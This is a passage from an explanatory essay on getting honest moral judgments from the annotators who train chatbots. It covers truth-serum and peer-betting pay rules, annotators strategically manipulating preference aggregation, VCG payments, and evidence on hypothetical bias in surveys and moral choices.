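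However, the 0.09 is weaker evidence of an effect than it looks. Cramér's V is zero when two distributions are identical and can't be negative, so chance differences between groups push it above zero. Calculated as it was here, it would average about 0.1 for two groups of this size if BTS had no effect. BTS could still have a small effect, but the data show no sign of one.

### Less prejudice or less honesty?

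*Does Truth Pay?* (Neville and Williams, 2025) did find a clear change, but it went against the prediction. Neville and Williams asked 877 people from six English-speaking countries how far they agreed with ten statements on sensitive subjects, such as that some groups of people are simply inferior to others, or that doctors spend too much time treating sickly older people. Because they assumed that some people hide such views, they predicted in a registered report that BTS would increase agreement.

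Agreement was instead lower under BTS. On a scale from 10 to 50, participants averaged 25.0 with ordinary pay and 23.1 with BTS, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. In another BTS group, the researchers paid the top scorers a bonus halfway through to convince participants that they would keep their promise. That group averaged 22.9, so the early payment made no detectable difference.

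One explanation is that BTS made people less honest. They knew the researchers would score their answers, so they may have tried to give answers the researchers would approve of. Another is that people thought more carefully and rejected stereotypes they would otherwise have accepted. Someone might agree at first that younger people are more productive at work, and then remember several productive older colleagues. The response times give little support to this second explanation, because people on BTS spent longer than the control group on the first part of the survey but not on the survey as a whole.

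The results for individual statements are also inconclusive. BTS significantly changed answers to four of them, moving people towards the more socially acceptable answer on three and away from it on the fourth, which was about discrimination against men. Neville and Williams concede that they may have misjudged which answers their participants considered acceptable.

The same ambiguity would arise with the Christmas request. If BTS increased support for the honest message, annotators might have thought harder and decided that a man shouldn't lie to his mother, or they might have guessed that an algorithm for detecting truth-telling would favour people who disapprove of lying.

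### Is it the rule, the promise or the prediction?

In a BTS survey, participants can earn a bonus, are told that honest answers earn more, and usually have to predict how other people will answer. Any of these could change their answers.

Making predictions cannot explain most of the favourable results, because the control groups in the experiments with invented items, the survey of psychologists and the coin flips made them too. It could still explain the arts vote and Schoenegger's 2021 result, where only people on BTS made predictions. Schoenegger and Verheyen therefore included one group that made predictions alongside its answers without any bonus, and another that could earn a bonus for "quality" without hearing about BTS. They found a few differences between the groups, but these disappeared under a test that allowed for chance in both groups being compared. The prediction task may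 have some influence, but the evidence for this is weak.

The effect of promising to reward truth is harder to separate from the effect of the payment rule itself. Participants in Bayesian truth serum (BTS) experiments typically read that MIT researchers have developed a method for detecting or rewarding the truth, and that it was published in *Science*, but they don't learn the formula. Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2025), in *Peer betting to elicit unverifiable information*, call this the "intimidation method". If it works because people believe the promise, a researcher who made the same announcement but assigned the bonuses at random might get the same answers, at least in a short survey.

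Weaver and Prelec ran one small experiment without the promise. They told 27 people only that their pay would depend on their own answers and those of earlier participants, then showed them their BTS payment after each item. At first, these people claimed more invented items than people who had read the promise. These false claims became less common during the survey, and in the last quarter the group was at least as honest as the one with the promise. So people can learn from the payments alone that a false claim costs them money. But this group had an easier task than most annotators would, because Weaver and Prelec reused the scores from an earlier group that had already answered fairly honestly. Annotators who started together without a promise would be learning from payments based on one another's bad answers.

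Disbelief, a common explanation when BTS fails, doesn't fit Neville and Williams's results well. If people had doubted the promise, an early bonus should have changed their answers. But the early bonus may have confused them, as only 76% of the people offered it could later say what share of participants would earn a bonus, compared with 96% of the other BTS group. In any case, disbelief would better explain BTS having no effect than answers moving in the opposite direction.

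### Explaining the rule openly

Baillon and colleagues designed a rule simple enough to explain, called peer betting. A person who answers yes to a question earns the share of people who say yes minus a benchmark, which is the share expected beforehand. A person who answers no earns the opposite. If the benchmark is 44% and 54% say yes, each person who said yes earns 10 pence and each person who said no loses 10 pence. As with BTS, people should expect their honest answer to be more common than the benchmark implies.

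In their first experiment, 210 students in the United States guessed which of two boxes of coloured balls was the real one. Before each guess, they could count the zeros in a grid to earn a look at one ball from the real box. Students on peer betting did the counting 14 to 16 percentage points more often than those on a flat fee. Paying for correct guesses, which an employer cannot do with value judgments, raised the rate by 23 points. Students who had seen a ball generally made the guess it suggested, however the researchers paid them, so there was little dishonesty for peer betting to reduce.

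Baillon and colleagues then surveyed 642 students in Britain about lapses in Covid precautions during the autumn of 2020, such as standing too close to someone in a queue. They used the previous week's answers as the benchmark. When asked about lapses in the past week, students paid by peer betting admitted to them more often than students paid a flat fee. The difference was about 10 percentage points in one week and 8 or 9 points in the next. Showing the benchmark to students on a flat fee did not have this effect. In a parallel version that asked whether each lapse had happened at least twice, peer betting made no apparent difference.

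The extra admissions might mean that students searched their memories harder or were less embarrassed by the truth. But the rule also gave students who expected admissions to rise a reason to say yes, whether or not they had broken any guidelines. In the first week that would have been a reasonable bet, because the benchmark came from a flat-fee survey in which people had probably admitted too little. The following week's benchmark came from students who were already on peer betting, so betting on a rise is a less likely explanation for the second result, though still a possible one.

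Explaining a rule can also make answers worse. In 2022, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson studied a rule that gives people a better chance of winning a prize when the probability they state is more accurate, so that in theory they do best by stating the probability they believe. Participants who were told how the incentives worked gave more false reports, which tended towards the middle of the scale. Many of them didn't recognise that reporting their true belief was their best choice.

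A dislike of losing money can cause similar problems. *Lossed in translation* reports that proper scoring rules like this one often fail to get truthful reports in practice. In its laboratory experiment with 183 students in Amsterdam, adjusting the payments for loss aversion made the reports more truthful. These experiments concern probabilities, not moral views, but the original peer prediction rule uses the same kind of formula.

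An employer could avoid some of this confusion by keeping the formula secret and promising that honest answers earn the most, as the BTS researchers did. But their surveys were short, whereas annotators may work on a project for months and compare their pay with colleagues. The promise is also false for some annotators, such as members of a small religious community whose views are rarer than outsiders think. If 27 people could learn from their payments during a 60-item survey that lying reduced their earnings, annotators from that community could learn over several months that honesty reduces theirs.

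## What if annotators want to steer the model?

Peer prediction changes what annotators earn, but some annotators also care what the model learns. Someone who thinks chatbots should never help people lie may treat each comparison as a vote on how the chatbot will answer thousands of users. A flat fee doesn't counter this motive, because it pays as much for an exaggerated answer as for an honest one.

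Suppose five annotators rate one reply to the Christmas request from 0 to 10, and the developer uses the average. Four of them rate it 4, and the fifth sincerely thinks it deserves a 7. If she reports 7, the average is 4.6. If she reports 10, it rises to 5.2, which is closer to her own view. The others can offset this by lowering their ratings. If two of them report 2 and the other two report 3, the average returns to 4, where they want it. None of the five ratings is then sincere, and anyone who reads them will think the annotators disagreed far more than they did.

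The median, or middle rating, removes the temptation to exaggerate, because it is 4 whether the fifth annotator reports 7 or 10. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice for AI Alignment*, use a similar example and point out that the median is strategyproof here, meaning that nobody can bring it closer to their own rating by misreporting. An annotator can only move the median by reporting a rating on the other side of it, which moves it away from her own view. But the median would also stay at 4 if the fifth annotator sincerely thought the reply deserved a 10, so it ignores strong feelings as well as exaggeration. More sophisticated defences have the same problem.

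### Burying a rival reply

A choice between two replies seems to leave less room for tactics, since nobody can report a 10. But a reward model combines comparisons among many replies. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when people disagree, fitting the usual Bradley–Terry formula to their pooled choices ranks the replies by Borda count, an old voting rule. A reply's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins against the others:

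$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{b \neq a} p(a,b)$$

Here $m$ is the number of replies and $p(a,b)$ is the share of people who choose $a$ over $b$. The proof assumes that data is unlimited and that every pair of replies is equally likely to come up.

Voting theorists have long known that people can manipulate a Borda count. A reply's Borda score depends on how it does against every other reply, so annotators can lower the score of their favourite's main rival by voting against it in comparisons that don't include their favourite.

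In this example, 100 annotators rank three replies to the Christmas request: the honest message (A), the cover story (B), and advice to tell the mother he isn't coming without giving a reason (C). All of them rank B last, but 55 prefer C to A and 45 prefer A to C. The table shows what happens if some of A's supporters claim that B is better than C.

| A's supporters who misreport | Borda count of A | Borda count of C | A's score minus C's |
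|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5% | 77.5% | −0.20 |
| 11 | 72.5% | 72.0% | 0.02 |
| All 45 | 72.5% | 55.0% | 0.53 |

Eleven people are enough to put A ahead, even though nobody has misreported the comparison between A and C, which C still wins by 55 to 45. If C's supporters all retaliate by claiming that B is better than A, C returns to the top, but A's Borda count falls to 45% and B's rises to 50%. The reward model then scores B, the cover story, above A, the honest message, although all 100 annotators prefer A to B.

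This tactic works because training favours whichever reply scores highest. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that ordinary pooled RLHF would be strategyproof if annotators always chose the reply they prefer, or pretend to prefer, and the trained model chose between replies in the same proportions as the annotators did. The model would then behave as if it passed each request to a randomly chosen annotator. A's supporters would gain nothing by claiming that B beats C, because the model would only pick B over C more often, although they prefer C.

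Neither condition is realistic. If asked repeatedly about a close call, an annotator might choose A 60% of the time. She gains influence by choosing it every time, although few people would call that dishonest. Training also doesn't preserve proportions. In the earlier example with a weak penalty for drifting, a recorded share of 56% led the model to write the more popular reply 92% of the time. When small leads have such large effects, annotators have a reason to create them artificially.

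### One annotator against the group

Some newer methods try to treat disagreement more fairly by estimating each annotator's preferences separately and then combining them. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that annotators can manipulate two of these methods. In the paper's model, each annotator gives a weight to each measurable feature of a reply, and the annotator's satisfaction with the reply is the weighted sum of its features.

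If we call the two features in their example candour and warmth, a balanced reply scores 0.5 on each, and a candid reply scores 0.75 on candour and 0 on warmth. One annotator cares only about candour and the other only about warmth. If both are honest, the balanced reply gives them a total satisfaction of 1 and the candid reply gives them 0.75, so a method that maximises the total picks the balanced reply. But the first annotator can pretend to dislike warmth as much as she likes candour. The balanced reply then appears worthless to her, and the totals become 0.5 for the balanced reply and 0.75 for the candid one. The method now picks the candid reply, which raises her actual satisfaction from 0.5 to 0.75 and cuts the other annotator's from 0.5 to 0.

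The same trick works against MaxMin-RLHF, which is designed to protect whoever is least satisfied. Annotators can get the method to favor them by pretending to be less satisfied than they are.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that a single strategic annotator can destroy almost all of the group's welfare, meaning its average satisfaction. Their proof uses a feature that nobody cares about, which could be the number of semicolons. All but one of the annotators like reply A. The remaining annotator slightly prefers reply B, which is worthless to the others but full of semicolons, so he claims to care enormously about semicolons. The method then picks B, and the others lose nearly all their satisfaction while he gains very little.

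The harm has no fixed limit in this model because it grows with the strength of preference that the method lets people report. But the example assumes that the other annotators' preferences are weak enough for one report at maximum strength to outweigh them all combined. A developer could prevent this by scaling everyone's set of weights to the same overall size. That wouldn't stop the annotator who pretends to dislike warmth, because the candid reply would still win by 0.53 to 0.50.

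### The cost of making manipulation impossible

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any method that annotators cannot manipulate will, in the worst case, achieve at most $1/k$ of the welfare of the best policy, where $k$ is the number of annotators.

The proof relies on a result about elections that Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite published in the 1970s. If a voting rule involves no chance and nobody can manipulate it, it must either always follow one particular voter or only ever choose between the same two options. A rule that uses chance must pick at random among rules of these two kinds if nobody is to manipulate it.

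This can lead to a much worse choice. Suppose five annotators each have a different favourite reply. Each values their own favourite at 1 and the other four favourites at almost nothing, but they all value a sixth reply at 0.99, so it is worth 4.95 to the group. A method that follows one annotator, even one drawn at random, will pick somebody's favourite, which is worth only about 1 to the group. A method that chooses between two fixed replies may exclude the sixth.

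The bound describes the worst case, and real disagreements may reduce welfare much less. Wojtowicz and colleagues used people's actual choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot replies to calculate how well a model would do if it copied a randomly chosen person. It would lose only a limited part of the best achievable welfare. Such a model can do very badly when a few people care intensely about something that most people mildly oppose, but that pattern didn't arise in the four datasets.

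### A median for preferences

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, that is nearly strategyproof under extra assumptions. It separately estimates the weights that best explain each annotator's choices (the maximum likelihood estimate, or MLE), with a margin of error, and then takes the median weight for each feature. The developer chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable weights within those margins.

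The median protects each weight, as it protected the rating of 4, if training can adjust each feature without affecting the others. The annotator who cared only about candour lied about warmth because the two were tied together in the available replies. If the model could be fully candid and fully warm at once, she would have no reason to lie. It is hard to accept that features can be adjusted separately for the Christmas request, because a reply can't both supply a convincing cover story and decline to invent one. The method also assumes that satisfaction is a weighted sum of features the developer already knows.

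Under these assumptions, the most an annotator can gain by misreporting is roughly proportional to

$$\kappa\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

where $d$ is the number of features and $n$ is the number of comparisons each annotator makes. The factor $\kappa$ is larger when those comparisons cover the model's possible behaviour poorly. A hundred times as many comparisons cut the possible gain to a tenth. If annotators are honest, the loss of welfare compared with the best policy is at most about

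$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

leaving out constants, logarithms and another factor for coverage. The second term makes large pools demanding. With 15 features and 100 annotators, bringing it down to 0.1 would take 15 million comparisons from each person. The formula is an upper limit, so a real project might need far fewer, but the guarantee itself says little about projects in which each person judges a few hundred items.

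The first term shrinks as more annotators join because the proof assumes that the median approaches the mean. That is reasonable when preferences are spread evenly around the middle, but not when they are lopsided. If four-fifths of annotators rate a reply 4 and the rest rate it 7, the median stays at 4 and the mean at 4.6, however many people take part.

Lopsided preferences matter most when a minority has much more at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income Americans pay for college, while a minority badly needs the information. Ordinary preference learning favors the majority because a choice between two replies doesn't record how much it matters to the person choosing. Using the median would favor the majority too. Adding up the strength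 of people's preferences could protect the low-income students, but it would also reward anyone who exaggerated.

### Charging people for their influence

Economists have another way to discourage exaggeration. Under Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payments, each participant pays the amount by which their report leaves everyone else worse off.

Suppose three departments of a company share a chatbot whose tone can be cautious or blunt. A cautious tone is worth $50,000 to the legal department. A blunt tone is worth $30,000 to sales and $10,000 to customer support. The cautious tone wins by $50,000 to $40,000. Without the legal department, the others would have had the blunt tone, so legal pays the $40,000 they lose and comes out $10,000 ahead. Claiming that caution is worth $100,000 would change neither the tone nor the payment. If caution were worth only $35,000 to legal, claiming $50,000 would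 still secure it, but legal would pay $5,000 more than it was worth. Sales and support pay nothing, because neither changed the outcome.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, adapt these payments to training a language model for several groups, such as departments of a company or hospitals in a city. Each group submits its own reward model. They prove that without payments, a group that sees some value in every possible reply, but not the same value, can always gain by pretending to value its least favourite less. Their payment for group $i$ is

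$$p_i = W_{-i}(\text{model trained without } i) - W_{-i}(\text{model trained with } i),$$

where $W_{-i}$ is the value of a model to all the other groups, minus a penalty for moving it far from its starting point.

They tested the payments on versions of Llama 2 with two simulated groups. In one test, one group wanted harmless replies and the other wanted funny ones. A group that exaggerated its size or took a more extreme position got a model it liked better, but the amount it had to pay rose by more than the improvement was worth to it. Groups did best by reporting honestly in every setting they tried.

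To calculate the payments exactly, the developer has to train one extra model for each participant, leaving that participant out. The number of extra models therefore grows from three for three departments to a thousand for a thousand annotators. Sun and colleagues suggest using models saved partway through training, or stopping the extra runs early, but each shortcut weakens one of the guarantees.

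Charging hired annotators would also be awkward, since they came to earn money. *Network Intervention by Polling Strategic Agents* (2026), which studies how a planner can get honest answers from the people it polls, looks for ways to avoid payments because collecting money after each report is often infeasible. A developer could instead pay everyone a flat fee and deduct the VCG charge from it. The incentives would be the same, because a fee that doesn't depend on a person's answers gives them no reason to change those answers.

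A more basic problem is that VCG payments measure how much money an outcome is worth to someone, not what they think is right. An annotator may believe that lying to one's mother is wrong without caring what a chatbot tells strangers. Influence is then worth nothing to her, so she can avoid the deduction by choosing whatever she expects most others to choose. The payments would push her towards the majority, much as a bonus for matching does. Annotators who do care about the outcome would have more influence if they could afford to give up more of their fee. That is acceptable when departments are buying a shared tool, but it is a poor way to find out what people consider moral.

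### How likely is steering?

The theory shows that annotators can have a motive to steer the model, but not how many act on it. Kleine Buening and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which annotators might misreport to amplify particular biases or support narratives they favour. Sun and colleagues simulated their strategic groups, and Siththaranjan and colleagues draw the incentive to misreport from voting theory, not from observing annotators.

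In a large project, one annotator has very little influence. NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 dataset had more than 6,400 annotators, so the average annotator supplied less than 0.02% of the judgments. If an annotator who sincerely preferred A in 60% of close calls chose it every time, A's recorded share would rise by about 0.006 percentage points. To overturn a 55% majority, about 580 of the 6,400 would have to report the less popular answer every time. But they wouldn't need to coordinate if they shared a strong opinion. Low pay might make such a group more likely, since people who care about a subject need less money to take part.

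Each person has more influence in a smaller group. If a developer hires 20 lawyers to write rubrics, each writes about a twentieth of the criteria.

Many tactics also require knowledge that annotators don't have. A's supporters could bury C only because they knew it was A's main rival. Conitzer and colleagues note that people may have less incentive to vote strategically when they don't know others' preferences or the voting rule, but warn that organisers often can't ensure that people don't know these things. An annotator may not know which company will use the data, or whether the data will be used to train a model or only to test one. Annotators who don't know how a false answer will change the result risk making it worse by their own standards. But they can favour one political side in every comparison without any inside knowledge.

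Whether an annotator is steering the model depends on what the developer asked for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) points out that an annotator's job is sometimes to extend the designers' preferences to cases they have no time to judge. In that role, an annotator who follows her own morals is steering the model even if she is sincere, and gold questions based on the written policy may catch her. The same answers would be what the developer wanted if it had asked for people's own views.

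Users of a chatbot may be better able to steer it than hired annotators, because they know which product they are rating and choose when to give feedback. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes a way to filter and weight preference data from unvetted users. A filter for careless users might still miss someone who judges most replies well and misreports only on the subject they care about. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, a 2026 review by An and Du, lists how to stop users and annotators from steering models towards harmful or partisan behaviour as an unsolved problem.

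Users may also be able to open several accounts, which would let them manipulate even the median. If the fifth annotator in the rating example opened four more accounts and sincerely gave the reply a 7 from each, the median would rise from 4 to 7.

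## Do real stakes reveal moral values better than survey answers do?

An annotator who tries to steer a chatbot believes that her answers will change something. People who fill in surveys often don't believe that about theirs. Economists have long distrusted answers that have no consequences, and prefer to observe choices that do. By that standard, what people give up to avoid telling a white lie is better evidence of their values than choosing the honest message in the Christmas request, where they give up nothing.

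### How far people overstate what they would pay

Distrust of survey answers comes mostly from questions about money. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill in 1989, lawyers had to put a price on protecting Alaska's plants and animals, which nobody buys or sells. *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to* (Crane, 2018) traces the idea of hypothetical bias, the gap between stated and real choices, to that problem. Weaver and Prelec saw this gap in their vote on arts funding.

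Estimates of hypothetical bias, the gap between what people say they would spend and what they actually spend, vary. Penn and Hu (2018), in *Understanding hypothetical bias*, combined 131 studies and found that people said they would spend about twice what they actually spent. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* also gives a factor of two, from 87 studies, while *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods* gives a factor of 3.2, from 159 comparisons. But Foster and Burrows, in a review cited in *Anchors on prices of consumer goods only hold when decisions are hypothetical*, found a median overstatement of only 39% across 77 studies. A few very large gaps raise an average much more than a median, so these figures conflict less than they seem to, and the typical gap is probably modest.

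Hypothetical answers can also understate how much people will pay. *fMRI evidence of a hot-cold empathy gap in hypothetical and real aversive choices* found that people bid more to avoid eating unpleasant foods when the bids were real than when they were hypothetical.

Choices about sharing money are closer to moral judgments, but they show a less regular pattern. Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat (2024), in *Paying £1 or nothing in dictator games*, had 1,195 people divide £1 with a stranger. Average giving did not differ significantly between real and imaginary money, but the imaginary divisions clustered around an equal split. The later version, *Paying £1(£5) or nothing in dictator games* (2026), reports the same clustering with £5. *Taking games*, a meta-analysis of 39 experiments, reports that people take less money from others when the money is imaginary. Because the effect varies between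 tasks, researchers can't correct stated morals with a single factor, such as dividing them by two.

### When people have a reason to answer truthfully

Richard Carson and Theodore Groves argued in 2007 that only some survey questions give people a reason to answer truthfully. People have to care about the outcome and believe that their answers may influence it. Otherwise every answer serves them equally well, and economic theory cannot predict which one they will give.

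The form of the question matters too. Lewis, Richardson and Schuhmann (2025) describe the standard case, a single yes-or-no vote in a survey that may affect the decision, on a proposal that everyone must pay for if it passes. Suppose the proposal is a $20 levy to clean a beach. If a yes vote raises the chance of the levy by $q$, and the clean beach is worth $v$ dollars to a voter, then voting yes instead of no gains her

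$$q\,(v - 20).$$

For any $q$ above zero, this is positive only if the cleanup is worth more than $20 to her. If $q$ is zero, she gains nothing whatever she says. If payment is voluntary, she can vote yes and let others pay, so her gain is $qv$, and she should support the cleanup even if she values it at only $1.

Comparing two replies resembles a yes-or-no vote, though annotators can still rate a rival reply lower than they think it deserves. Pay is a bigger obstacle to honest answers. Suppose an annotator would value chatbots declining to write cover stories at $100, and she thinks her answer has a one-in-100,000 chance of deciding the matter. Her influence is then worth a tenth of a cent to her, less than a one-cent bonus for the other answer, so only her dislike of misreporting keeps her honest. Telling annotators that their answers matter may still make them more careful, but it gives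 them very little reason to resist a payment that favours one answer.

### Warnings, doubts and oaths

Researchers who can't attach real consequences to a question have tried to make people answer as if the consequences were real. Crane gives Penn and Hu's estimates of how much three methods reduce the gap between hypothetical and real answers. "Cheap talk", which warns people that respondents tend to exaggerate, reduced it by 41%, stressing that honest answers matter by 95%, and asking people how sure they were by 99%.

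Cheap talk has a mixed record. *Mitigating hypothetical bias in choice Experiments* (Xhakollari, Asioli and Nayga, 2025) closely examined 12 studies that had tested it and published their scripts, and only three of them found that it clearly worked.

The 99% figure for certainty questions also needs care. The researcher asks everyone who said yes how sure they are, then counts only those at or above a cutoff. Suppose 60 of 100 people say they would pay, but only 30 do. A cutoff of 7 out of 10 might leave 40 people, and a cutoff of 8 might leave 30. The cutoff of 8 removes the bias, but the researcher knows that only because of the 30 real payments. Penn and Hu (2023), in *Adjusting and Calibrating Elicited Values Based on Follow-up Certainty Questions*, found that the method can overcorrect as well as correct. A researcher studying moral judgments has no real payments to help set the cutoff.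 Dropping unsure annotators would also remove people who have thought about the question and find it hard.

Researchers can ask for honesty directly by having people take an oath. In an experiment published in 2013, Nicolas Jacquemet and colleagues had people swear on their honour to answer truthfully before bidding in an auction. The highest bidder won but paid only the second-highest bid, so people did best by bidding what the item was worth to them. In one version, the researchers assigned each bidder a value and could check the bids against it. Hypothetical bids under oath matched the assigned values better than bids without an oath, even real-money ones. In another version, about protecting dolphins, the oath lowered the highest bids and led some people who would have bid nothing to bid something.

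An employer could easily ask annotators to take an oath, since it costs almost nothing. But these bidders earned nothing by breaking theirs, and when Weaver and Prelec paid people for false claims, those who had taken an oath still made many. Neither experiment tested people who were months into a job they were afraid of losing.

### Five mice or one

Real and hypothetical moral choices can differ even when no money is involved. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets built a real version of the trolley problem, in which a person can save five people from a runaway trolley by diverting it towards one, for *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (2018). They told 192 students, one at a time, that a very painful but non-lethal electric shock would hit a cage of five mice in 20 seconds. The student could press a button to send the shock to a single mouse instead. The machine delivered no shocks, but the students did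 not know this. Another 83 students only read about the situation and said what they would do.

Among the readers, 34% said they would not press the button, but only 16% of the students in the room chose not to press it. Answers to ten standard dilemmas, such as whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one person for several, predicted what readers said they would do about the mice, but not what the students in the room did. The answers did predict how much those students doubted their decision and how uncomfortable they felt.

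Realism may not explain all of this. Only the students in the room had an experimenter behind them and a timer in front of them. The researchers also did not report assigning students to the two groups at random. The students in the room were on average 55% sure that no shocks would come, so for many of them the choice was somewhere between real and imagined.

The dilemma scale's failure to predict real behaviour is weaker evidence than it looks. *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?* (Bostyn and Roets, 2019), a reply to critics, argues that the real-life group was large enough to reveal a link as strong as the one among readers. But one extra point on the scale multiplied the odds of pressing the button by 2.14 among readers and by 1.35 in the real-life group, and a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

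In a later experiment, reported in *Beyond Hypotheticals* (2024), 438 people made a similar choice involving minor but real physical harm to others. This time, answers to the usual imaginary dilemmas moderately predicted what people did, according to the paper's newer version, *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*. Each person chose twice, and about a third switched the second time, mainly to spread the harm more fairly. Their first choices alone would not have shown that they cared about fairness.

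### Why a price list can flatter people more than a direct offer

Bénabou, Falk and colleagues (2024) show in *Eliciting Moral Preferences under Image Concerns* that the wish to look good inflates moral choices even when those choices cost people money, and that the size of this effect depends on how researchers ask.

They compare two common methods. In a direct choice, a person either takes a fixed sum or gives it up so that a charity receives a donation. On a price list, the person makes this choice for many sums, and a computer then draws one of the sums and carries out the choice made for it. In their model, someone making a direct choice tries to maximise

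$$(ve - c)\,a + \mu\,\hat{v}(a).$$

Here $a$ is 1 for the donation and 0 for the money, $c$ is the money given up, and $ve$ is what the donation is worth to the person, in euros. The term $\hat{v}(a)$ is how caring the choice makes the person look, and $\mu$ is how much that matters to them. If $\mu$ is zero, both methods reveal the person's true value.

Suppose a quarter of people are like Alice, who values the donation at €110, and the rest are like Bob, who values it at €20. If appearances didn't matter, both would take €120 over the donation.

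Now suppose that looking like an Alice instead of a Bob is worth €16. Offered €120 directly, Alice donates. She loses €10 by her own valuation, but taking the money would make her look average, and standing out is worth €12 to her. On a list of prices spread evenly from zero to €200, she can stand out without exaggerating. The average cost to Bob of claiming that he would refuse any price up to $c$ is

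$$L(c) = \frac{(c-20)^2}{400}.$$

Matching Alice's €110 would cost him about €20, so he doesn't try. Alice can state her true value, and she takes the money at €120.

If looking like an Alice is worth €340, the ranking of the two methods reverses, and Bobs imitate Alices more often on the list than in the direct choice. A direct donation costs Bob €100. If everyone donated, donors would look average, which is worth only €85 to him, so some Bobs don't donate and about 85% of people do. On the list, refusing every price costs Bob €81 on average, because the computer is as likely to draw a low price as a high one. That is less than the €85 he gains from looking average, so everyone refuses every price.

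| What looking like Alice is worth | Donate when offered €120 directly | Choose the donation at €120 on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% |
| €16 | 25% | 0% |
| €340 | 85% | 100% |

On the price list, people state the highest price they would refuse but give up only the average of the prices below it, which Bénabou and colleagues call the cheap-act effect. Someone who claims to refuse everything up to €150 also gives up nothing if the computer draws €180, so the claim is partly cheap talk. When little is at stake for anyone's reputation, these savings matter less than the discouraging effect of having to match a high number.

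### Saving a life in front of a committee

Bénabou and colleagues tested the prediction with 697 people in Bonn. The €350 donation would treat five tuberculosis patients in India, enough to save one life on average. Some participants chose directly between the donation and €100 for themselves, and others chose between the donation and each amount on a list from zero to €200. In the low-visibility groups, not even the experimenters could connect a choice to a name. In the high-visibility groups, participants knew beforehand that they would have to read their choice aloud to a committee of three while it was projected on the wall. The researchers carried out the choices of one randomly drawn pair in each session.

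| Chose to save a life instead of taking €100 | Low visibility | High visibility |
|---|---|---|
| Direct choice | 58.8% | 62.5% |
| Price list | 48.3% | 71.9% |

Visibility added 24 percentage points on the list but only about four in the direct choice, and those four could be chance. The difference between the two effects is statistically significant. The reversal is less certain, because neither gap between the methods is quite significant on its own (p = 0.065 and 0.070). When 366 other people chose between money and a voucher for university merchandise, a choice that doesn't reflect on their morals, the two methods gave similar results.

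The data fit the general idea better than they fit the simple model. The experiment tested €100, the average price on its list, so refusing the whole list costs Bob no less than turning down the single offer. A population of only Alices and Bobs therefore could not have produced the full reversal at that price.

Given these results, researchers should be cautious when people seem unwilling to give up a principle for any amount of money. Among participants using the list, 26% refused even €200 when visibility was low, and 44% did when it was high. A researcher who saw only the second figure might conclude that nearly half of people would not trade a life for money, when many of them apparently would refuse only in front of a committee.

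Anonymity doesn't solve the problem completely, because people also want to think well of themselves. *Identity as Self-Image* (Bénabou and Henkel, 2025) reviews evidence that this desire affects private donations and anonymous survey answers, and lists hypothetical bias as another of its effects. If people exaggerate their morals when doing so may cost them €100, annotators could well do the same, since picking the honest message flatters them and costs them nothing.

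### Paying for correct answers about politics

Political scientists have also used money to reduce partisan posturing. American Democrats and Republicans often give different answers to factual questions, such as how the economy did under a particular president. Bullock, Gerber, Hill and Huber paid some people for correct answers. According to passages the economist Bryan Caplan quotes in a blog post, *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, this shrank the gap between the parties by about 55% in one experiment and 60% in another. Paying people both for correct answers and for admitting they didn't know shrank it by about 80%.

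Bullock and colleagues think many of the unpaid answers were cheerleading, meant to make a party look good. Caplan argues that partisans may believe what they say and think harder when an error costs them money. Both explanations predict that people will answer more accurately when paid, so that result alone can't show which is right.

An employer cannot use the same method for values. It can pay people for giving the correct unemployment rate, but paying them for the correct view of how much unemployment is acceptable would reward agreement with the employer, as a gold question on morals does. Paying people to admit ignorance is easier to copy and could reduce non-attitudes (answers from people who have no view). But if people earn the same fee for "no view" as for a verdict, choosing "no view" becomes the quickest way to earn it.

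Paying people for accurate answers can fail to make them more accurate, even when the questions have correct answers. In *Incentives, Search Engines, and the Elicitation of Subjective Beliefs*, Grewenig, Lergetporer and colleagues (2019) asked more than 3,600 people in Germany to guess how much public schools spend per pupil and how much people with different qualifications earn. A bonus for roughly correct answers raised the share of school spending guesses that were close enough to earn it from 37% to 50%. The bonus made guesses about earnings no more accurate, although people spent about 20 seconds longer on them.

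The school figures were easier to find online. The share of people who gave a figure that appeared among the top Google results was 2% without the bonus and about 14% with it. Encouraging another group to search, without a bonus, improved answers by about as much as the bonus did. The researchers had wanted to know what people already believed, but the bonus led some people to report a search result instead.

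A bonus for the "right" moral answer could likewise send annotators to the client's guidelines or a chatbot.

### What a costly choice leaves out

Even without posturing, a costly choice does not measure only moral conviction. Someone gives up money for a cause as long as the price is below

$$c^* = \frac{m + s}{\lambda},$$

where $m$ is the strength of their moral reasons, $s$ is the value of looking good, and $\lambda$ is how much one more euro matters to them. Take two people with equally strong moral reasons, $m = 60$, and no interest in appearances. If $\lambda$ is 1 for a student and 0.4 for a well-paid lawyer, the student's limit is €60 and the lawyer's is €150. A study that ranked people by what they gave up would rank the lawyer as more moral.

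A more basic objection is that people often do what they think is wrong. Bénabou and colleagues chose the tuberculosis donation to make one option unambiguously more moral, so they were not asking which option was better. A participant who took the €100 may have completely agreed that saving a life was better.

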